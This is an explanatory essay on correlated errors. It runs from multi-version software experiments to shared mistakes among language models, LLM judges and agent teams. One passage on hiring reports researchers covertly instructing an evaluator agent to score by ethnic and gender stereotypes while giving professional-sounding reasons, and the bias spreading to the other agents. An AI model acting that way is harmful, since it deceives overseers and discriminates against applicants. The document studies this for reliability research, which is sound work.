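*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar reflections, checked them against 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

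The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted a failure if a program crashed or got any of its 241 yes-or-no results wrong.

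Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

Some of this would happen by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the 27 fail on a given input is:

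P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the chance that none of the 27 programs fails, (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₂₇), and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates in the experiment, the formula predicts 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The standard deviation is about 11, so the actual count was roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence at the 99% level.

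About half of the faults found in the programs affected more than one of them. One such fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at one point between the other two is 0 degrees if they lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

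In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't learned these mistakes in the same class. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how this could happen. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two teams working separately are like two random draws from this population. On any particular input, one version's failure says nothing about the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

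P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average of θ over the inputs, which is also the failure rate of a typical version, so two versions would fail together at a rate of E[θ]² if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs (the σ² in the formula for averaging measured the size of each agent's errors). Var(θ) can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

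Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all versions fail on each hard input, and none fail on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.005² of inputs, or 25 per million. But all failures occur on the hard inputs, where two versions both fail a quarter of the time, so both fail on 0.01 × 0.25 of inputs, or 2,500 per million, a hundred times as many. If one version fails, the input must be hard, which raises the chance that the other also fails from 0.5% to 50%.

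Two programs can fail on the same input even if their teams made different mistakes. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in the 1986 experiment looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Similarly, a bank could buy three document readers from unrelated suppliers and find that they all fail on a blurred payslip, each for a different reason.

Whether a vote helps depends on how hard the hard inputs are. The table shows how often a vote fails on a hard input.

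| Share of versions that the input defeats | One version | Vote of three | Vote of five | Vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | close to 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | close to 100% |

In the example with 2,500 joint failures, a vote among any number of versions is no better than a single version. If most versions fail on an input, adding more versions makes the result worse, because the majority is usually wrong.

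Eckhardt and Lee thought that inputs this hard would be rare in practice. In the case they considered reasonable, no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail, and a typical version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Voting then helps a great deal, but getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, when five would be enough if versions failed independently. They chose these numbers for illustration, because nobody had measured how difficulty varies in real software.

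### Using different methods on purpose

Teams can also work in deliberately different ways, for instance with different programming languages or methods of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If an input defeats a share θA of the versions written with method A and a share θB of those written with method B, then:

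P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Two versions can therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which was impossible in the earlier model.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each of two methods, and each hard input defeats half of the versions written with that method. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, a version from one and a version from the other fail together on 2,500 inputs per million, as before. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the figure is 1,250, and if they share none, it is zero. The figure matches the 25 per million that independence predicts only if the methods share one hard input in a hundred.

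Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. They are more optimistic about the weaker claim that, if two methods are equally reliable, two versions written with different methods should on average fail together less often than two written with the same method. This claim applies to systems that fail only if both versions do, such as a reactor with two separate shutdown programs. When three versions decide by majority vote, mixing methods can make the system less reliable.

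Keeping teams apart also makes mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written versions for its 777 because they would have restricted the communication between software engineers and system engineers that helps to find these mistakes. A vote between versions can't correct them if every team follows the same specification.

### The dispute over the experiment

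Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming rather than N-version programming done properly. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. They also pointed to a NASA project in which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues studied 20 versions written by 60 programmers at four universities. That project used a more elaborate development process and one of the critics took part, but its results were also inconsistent with the versions failing independently.

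The critics also cited their own later experiment, in which six versions had 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. This doesn't show that the versions failed independently, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that the specification in that experiment was 64 pages long and described the algorithms in detail, which left the teams little room to differ.

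Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the majority make the same error. If three versions give three different answers, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but a railway can turn its signals red, and a bank can pass a disputed payslip to a member of staff. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, though. Knight and Leveson held a separate vote on each of the 241 results and got the same outcome. Each result is a yes or a no, so any two versions that get it wrong give the same answer.

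The experiment also produced evidence in favour of voting. Across all possible groups of three programs, the average failure rate was about 40 per million, compared with 700 for a single program. In the NASA project, voting in threes cut the rate from about 6,000 per million to 200. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. But if the 27 student programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have failed only about once per million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

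An error of that size matters most where standards are highest, as in US aviation, where the rules effectively allow a critical system no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level of reliability. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues use, 99% confidence in that failure rate would require about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or half a million machines running for a year.

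### The same experiment with AI programmers

The method used to be rare because writing several versions of a program multiplied its cost. AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification and AI agents in place of students. Their 69 attempts covered five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

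Of those 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. The other 21 tended to fail on the same inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form a long, flat triangle.

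Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a much smaller improvement than the students' programs got. Much of even this improvement was due to one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half the total and raised the average for single programs. Without it, that average would have been about 173. Every program from OpenAI's Codex tool that passed the acceptance tests never failed afterwards, so a buyer who happened to choose Codex would not have needed a vote. The buyer could not have learned this from the 200 acceptance tests, because all 48 programs had passed them.

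A test on a wider range of tasks had similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 competition-style problems. They measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a vote among several programs, passed every test for a problem. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five, a little under half of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

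Using different models therefore helped, but asking for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests the programs failed. Some pairs of models shared far fewer failures than others. Programs written by different models can still fail on the same inputs, so a buyer could make a vote among programs more reliable by testing which ones fail together before choosing them.

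## Different language models that give the same wrong answers

Programs written by different AI models often fail on the same inputs, so the models may well share mistakes when they answer questions directly. Public leaderboards make this easy to check because they record many models' answers to the same questions. Kim and colleagues used two of them. One, run by the company Hugging Face, provided answers from 349 mostly downloadable models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, provided answers from 71 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to 14,042 questions.

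Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so random wrong answers would match 13% of the time, but the average pair matched 42%.

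Shared wrong answers make disagreement between models a less reliable warning of error. Suppose a bank investigates every difference between two models' answers. When both models are wrong, it would notice 87% of the time if they gave the same wrong answer at the Hugging Face chance rate, but only 58% of the time at the measured rate.

### Which models agree most

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to their agreement, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table shows how often, by those estimates, two models would give the same answer when both are wrong. "More accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model.

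| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies and designs | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 46% | 62% |
| Average accuracy, same basic design | 47% | no data |
| Both more accurate, different companies and designs | 45% | 74% |

On Helm, accuracy matters far more than who made the models. Two accurate models from different companies share more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, the effect of accuracy starts smaller but grows quickly, reaching 54% for two models that are each two standard deviations above average. These characteristics explain about a third of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face and three fifths on Helm.

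Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A bank that bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost no protection on questions like these.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They used a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

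CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.097/0.347, or 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each option, so a model that gives two answers 51% and 49% counts as very close to one that gives them 49% and 51%.

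Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test collections. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are ones other models also make.

The questions themselves may explain some of this agreement. A model that no longer makes simple mistakes will mostly miss questions that have a very plausible wrong answer, and other good models will choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right and better models may be more likely to choose them.

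### Estimates and forecasts

The multiple-choice format can also make models' errors similar. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letters instead of following the answers. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably can't explain agreement among hundreds of models, but it is a good reason to look at tasks without answer options.

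*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.59, so combining any number of such models can be worth no more than 1.7 independent ones. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

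Forecasts of real events gave an even higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event in 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

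The way the correlation is measured accounts for part of it. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, so forecasters' errors tend to be in the same direction. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro says correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical among people, but this is a fair comparison only if those people were answering similar questions.

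The models' shared bias is clearer evidence. All three overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

### One model checking another

Companies often use one language model to grade or check another's work. When the two models make the same mistakes, the grading model scores the work too highly, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

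Suppose a judge model is right on 80 out of 100 questions and grades another model that is right on 70. On 12 questions both give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks as correct. On four others the model is right but the judge is wrong, so the judge marks the model's answers as wrong. The model therefore scores 78 instead of 70. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because a judge marks right answers as wrong when its own answers are wrong.

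Goel and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of written answers from 39 models. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when those models came from other families. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being graded, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee neutral scores.

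A panel of judges has the same weakness. Kohli tested nine judges on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

### Twenty employers with different models

Shared errors can also affect people who are turned down in one place and try another. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 real job descriptions, and used the scores to simulate hiring. In one simulation, up to 20 firms filled the same kind of job, and each interviewed its model's top-ranked quarter of applicants.

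If all 20 firms shared one model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms ranked applicants at random, the chance of rejection by all 20 would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion a single model would cause, but many more applicants were still shut out than if the firms had chosen independently.

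Not all of that 20% is due to error. If 20 perfect recruiters looked for the same skills, they would all reject the same unsuitable people. Kim and colleagues note that some exclusion may be acceptable for this reason. A random ranking usefully illustrates independence, but no employer would want to hire that way.

In a second simulation, 30 firms each had to hire one of the 60 applicants. Successful applicants were more likely to get a job they preferred when every firm used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory of shared hiring algorithms predicted. Sending more applications also helped less. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm, compared with seven times as likely with random rankings.

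Among the options that used models, sharing a single model was the worst for the firms, measured by how many of the best applicants found jobs. The best option was for each firm to use one of the newest models. These agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost diversity. The newest models dated from 2024, and people had rated only 30 of the résumés, so the ranking of the options may not hold for current models.

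### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious cause is shared training data. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce factual errors in that text. Spiro's forecasts fit this explanation, because the models were most overconfident about subjects, such as technology, that human forecasters had been overconfident about before ChatGPT existed. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87, but across only five subject areas.

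*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested this cause more directly by training models with and without shared components. Sharing training data reliably led several systems to give the same people bad outcomes. Sharing a base model, which developers then adapt to different tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how they adapted it. The systems were older and smaller than today's language models, but the experiment has the advantage that the researchers chose what the systems shared.

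Shared training methods may contribute too. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among models that had also been trained to follow instructions. Developers often do this training with similar kinds of human feedback, and sometimes with text written by another company's model. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis of models including Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model design, suggested that changing the design might not be enough to make errors more varied.

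Mistakes in the answer key also look like shared errors, because every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an audit that flagged 5.5% of its questions for possible answer-key mistakes. Removing those questions changed the average error that models shared on a question by only 5.3%, so the answer key was not the main cause of the shared errors in that study.

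The remaining cause is that some questions are hard for every model. Eckhardt and Lee had already identified difficult inputs as a reason why separately written programs fail together. This cause is the hardest to separate from the others, and researchers disagree about how much of the agreement it explains.

### How much agreement is too much

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each group. Both models are then wrong on 13% of all questions, while their overall error rate of 30% would suggest 9%. The difference makes the models look more similar than they are, but it arises entirely because some questions are harder than others.

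Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the evidence for similar models has this problem. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method also treats each wrong option separately, so a tempting wrong answer counts as a feature of the question. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

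This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same gap in its knowledge, the method rates questions that fall in that gap as difficult. Jo and colleagues showed this by starting with OpenAI's models alone, which hardly seemed related. As they added models from other companies, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models missed, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. A group of models can therefore look independent because none of them is different enough to reveal what the others have in common.

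Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They recommend that researchers decide in advance which causes of agreement they consider normal, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results. They conclude that the Helm data are inconclusive, while the Hugging Face data show some monoculture. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had developed the models than to which subjects they were good at.

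Measuring difficulty without using the models avoids the circularity. Each of Kohli's questions had answers from 100 people, so how much they disagreed shows how hard it was. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, but the real panel reached 72%. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of that shortfall, or 14% when Kohli divided the questions more finely. Goel and colleagues also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. These results count against difficulty as the main explanation only if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for language models.

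The choice of baseline makes little difference to a bank that wants to know whether two models will catch each other's mistakes. In the example, both are wrong on 13% of questions, whatever the reason. The baseline matters more when the bank decides how to reduce these errors. A differently trained model could help if shared training causes them, but if some payslips are too blurred to read, the bank needs a better copy or a phone call to the employer.

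### What a second supplier adds

A lower correlation between two models' errors does not always mean many fewer joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relationship for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then:

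Both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A moderately more accurate pair of models can therefore be safer than a more varied pair.

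Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations in this example among 15 downloadable models. They judged each claim with a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for different families. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers also reduced joint errors, but only because it was more accurate, since the errors were no more independent.

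Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some joint errors without knowing the right answers. A bank could ask two models whether an applicant's income is above 30,000, and separately whether it is 30,000 or below. Exactly one of these must be true, so if the two models say yes to both questions, they have accepted the same false claim. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check can't detect a joint error when both models' answers are consistent but wrong, and models trained to be consistent make more errors of that kind.

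Anchan and Sen warned that with more than two models, pairwise correlations can hide the most serious failures. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and are fully independent, all three are wrong together an eighth of the time. If the first two are still independent but the third is wrong exactly when they are both right or both wrong, every pair remains uncorrelated, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time.

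*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a gap of about this size among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern. But if the key is right, neither a vote among these models nor a program that picks the best one for each problem could answer more than 94.8% correctly.

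Voting often does much worse than that limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one was correct on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the correct models were often outvoted. Kohli's panel was also less accurate than its best judge on two of three sets of questions, and only 0.2 percentage points better on the third. A buyer who can tell in advance which model is best may do better using that model alone.

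### Training and choosing models that differ

Developers could try to make models less alike from the start. Cohen and colleagues had shown that retraining on the same data with different random choices can reduce joint errors, unless the data lack the relevant cases. Their guarantee requires a stable training method, meaning one whose answer on a particular case rarely changes if it gets a fresh dataset but makes the same random choices. Let q be the chance that one trained model gets the case wrong, and let ρ here be the chance that two fresh datasets lead to different answers. For most datasets, the chance that all k retrained models are wrong is then at most:

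(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of datasets, three models are all wrong at most 0.8% of the time. Three models trained on separate datasets would all be wrong much less often, about one time in 8,000 (0.05³).

Stable training methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues think dividing the data among the models is usually more practical. Each model then learns from less data and may be less accurate, but the models are less likely to have the same gaps. For some idealised problems, two models each trained on half the data have a better guarantee against joint errors than one model trained on all of it and used twice. These results are for programs that give yes-or-no answers. Nobody has yet extended them to language models, and developers would find it hard to divide internet training data among those models.

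Buyers can instead choose existing models that differ from one another. To test which models fail together, a buyer needs questions with known answers, and may not have any. Tieman and Markou tried to use file compression to predict shared errors from ordinary chat responses.

A compressor shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it, so compressing two texts together saves more space if their patterns are similar. Suppose two models' answers to the same prompt compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 bytes together. Their distance is (800 − 400)/500, or 0.8. If the answers shared more patterns and compressed to 600 bytes together, the distance would be 0.4. Length and the mix of characters also affect these figures. Tieman and Markou therefore repeated the calculation with the characters of each answer shuffled, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions predicted.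 The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text.

They applied the measure to 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten families of benchmarks. Pairs that differed more on the measure shared fewer errors, even among pairs with similar accuracy and answers of similar meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten families and averaged −0.216, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs ranked. With better methods of comparing meaning, it weakened to between −0.13 and −0.11.

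Even a weak signal can help when there are many combinations to choose from. The 38 models can form 501,942 groups of five. Tieman and Markou picked the 200 most varied groups for each benchmark family and had each group decide by majority vote. On average, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by other groups whose members were equally accurate. Correct answers rose only from 71.6 to 72.4, because the varied groups reached no majority on some of the questions where they avoided a wrong answer.

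The benefit might be larger if buyers could choose from more varied models, since the 38 models came from 20 providers but differed little. Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools or exchange messages. In such systems, one model's output becomes another's input, so a shared bias could grow as the models work.

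## Groups of agents that lose their differences by talking

Models that answer separately already share many errors. Agents in a team also read one another's answers, which can make them even more alike. The bank's vote among three agents was wrong only 0.7% of the time when each erred independently in 5% of cases. If two of the three document readers instead adopt the third one's figure, the vote is wrong 5% of the time and always unanimous. Discussion can also help, for instance if one reader notices a digit that the others missed. The readers agree in both cases, so the bank can't tell from their agreement whether they found the right income or copied a wrong one.

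When agents' behaviour becomes more alike, researchers call it homogenisation. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of language models doing three kinds of work.

| Task | Agents that give scores | Scale | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Four reviewers, for security, efficiency, correctness and readability | 1 to 5 | 280 programming tasks |
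| Hiring | Four evaluators with different criteria | 1 to 5 | 200 résumés in 40 versions each |
| Peer review | Three reviewers with different outlooks | 1 to 10 | 1,950 papers submitted to a conference |

In most teams, every agent ran on the same model but had different instructions. In each of five rounds, the agents gave scores with reasons and then saw a combined account of what the team had said. In the coding task, another agent wrote the program and revised it after each round of reviews.

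### Conformity, polarisation and inertia

Ganesh and colleagues use three measures. A group shows conformity if the variance of its members' scores falls from one round to the next. It shows polarisation if the average score moves closer to either end of the scale, and inertia if the average changes by less than in the previous round.

Suppose four reviewers score a program 2, 3, 4 and 5, then change their scores to 3, 4, 4 and 5 in the second round and 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the third. The variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5 and then 0.19, which shows conformity. The average rises from 3.5 to 4 and then 4.25, towards the top of the scale, which shows polarisation. The second rise is smaller than the first, 0.25 compared with 0.5, which shows inertia.

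The real teams showed all three patterns. In most set-ups, the variance fell to about half its starting value or lower. The average score moved up to half a point towards one end of the scale, and its last change was less than about a fifth the size of its first. Inertia was the strongest pattern, and polarisation in hiring was the weakest.

None of this is necessarily bad. Reviewers who correct one another's mistakes will also come closer to agreement, become more certain and then stop changing their minds. In the coding task, the program can improve between rounds, so it may deserve its higher scores. We can't tell from these measures whether a group is learning or agreeing on an error, so the practical consequences are more informative than the scores.

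### What the teams got wrong

Code review reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But Ganesh and colleagues found that several kinds of flaw became more common from round to round in the programs that reviewers considered fit to use, those with an average score of at least 3. One of these flaws lets an attacker use a trusted website's link to send visitors to a different site.

A flaw can become rarer while reviewers approve more programs that contain it. Suppose 20 of the 280 programs start with a certain flaw, and the reviewers approve five of those. After five rounds, only 12 programs have the flaw, but the reviewers have become more lenient and approve nine. In the actual teams, some flaws also became more common in the code, because the agent that wrote it kept putting them back and the reviewers no longer objected.

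Many of these blind spots appeared with several different models. Unrelated companies could therefore have the same security flaw in their software and be open to the same attack. But the programming tasks were designed to provoke such flaws, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

For two rounds of the hiring task, Ganesh and colleagues secretly instructed one of the four evaluators to favour applicants according to stereotypes about ethnicity and gender, and to justify its scores in purely professional terms. The versions of each résumé differed only in details that hinted at the applicant's background, such as hobbies and languages. The other evaluators soon gave biased scores too, and continued to do so after the researchers removed the instructions.

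A panel of four dilutes one member's bias less when that bias influences the others. If one evaluator takes a point off an applicant's score, the average falls by 0.25 if the others are unaffected, but by 0.625 if they each move half a point in the same direction. In tests with one of the models, bias in the early rounds affected the final score far more than the same bias later, when the scores had mostly stopped changing. A bank that finds a faulty agent in a team therefore has to replace it and redo the decisions it took part in, without showing the other agents what they wrote before.

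In peer review, the gap between the average scores of different research areas widened over the rounds, and the same areas did well or badly with every model. This is weaker evidence of harm, because the papers in some areas may have been better, and discussion may have revealed this. But if the preferences are mistaken, conferences that use such teams would all be unfair to the same fields.

### The same agents alone and in a group

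Agents can change their answers because of what other agents write, but their answers may also drift when they work alone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* by running the same agents with and without access to what the others wrote.

Each group had 25 agents, all running on one of three small downloadable models. Every agent had a job, such as nurse or shop owner, and a starting opinion on abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. Twelve agents started on each side, and one was neutral. For ten rounds, they read other agents' arguments and wrote new ones. In the solo version, the same agents began with the same statements, but then each read only its own previous text. Another model rated every statement from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

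The average variance of these ratings was 0.573 in the first round. The table shows what happened to it.

| What each agent read | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own text | 0.324 | 44% |
| All 24 other agents | 0.075 | 86% |
| About six others, mostly neighbours on a ring | 0.165 | 70% |
| Six or seven others, mostly from its own half of the group | 0.097 | 82% |

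The groups ended less diverse than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, so conversation did reduce diversity. But solo agents also became less diverse, which suggests that half of the average fall in groups where everyone read everyone would have happened without conversation. Almost all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Part of it may have occurred because only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their opinion.

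In 53 of the 108 groups, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents held the same extreme position. If the agents had averaged their views instead, they would have ended near neutral, because the two sides were equally large at the start. The groups became more extreme, while the solo agents became more moderate on average.

These questions have no correct answer, so the groups can't have been converging on the truth. Polling one of the 21 unanimous groups would give 25 matching answers but no more information than asking one agent. The experiment also can't show that a panel of checkers would miss more mistakes after a discussion, because there were no mistakes to count. Larger models might behave differently. The model that rated the statements matched a human's label in only 62% of cases, though it was within one step on a seven-step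 scale in 92.5%.

The results are less informative about how to connect agents. Groups with fewer links kept more variety on average, but the only statistically clear difference was between the ring and the groups where every agent read all the others. That difference was no longer clear when Fadel and colleagues used the positions the agents themselves reported.

### How long the remedies lasted

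Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to the way agents discuss:

- With a private anchor, each agent keeps a private opinion that the others never read, and its instructions tell it to lean on its own view when it writes in public.
- In order-balanced debate, each agent answers twice, with the two sides' arguments in opposite orders. Its position changes only if both answers move in the same direction. The software also hides names, merges near-identical arguments, revives arguments for a side that has almost disappeared, and gives agents that have stopped changing a case for the other side.
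- With role-grounded reasoning, each agent first writes an observation specific to its job, and may not give other agents' agreement as a reason.

They ran each remedy in 108 groups.

| Remedy | Variance in round 10 | Average round by which variance halved | Groups where it halved within ten rounds | Groups classed as ending on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 2.8 | 105 | 53 |
| Private anchor | 0.179 | 3.9 | 89 | 46 |
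| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 4.0 | 91 | 5 |
| Role-grounded reasoning | 0.187 | 3.6 | 84 | 47 |

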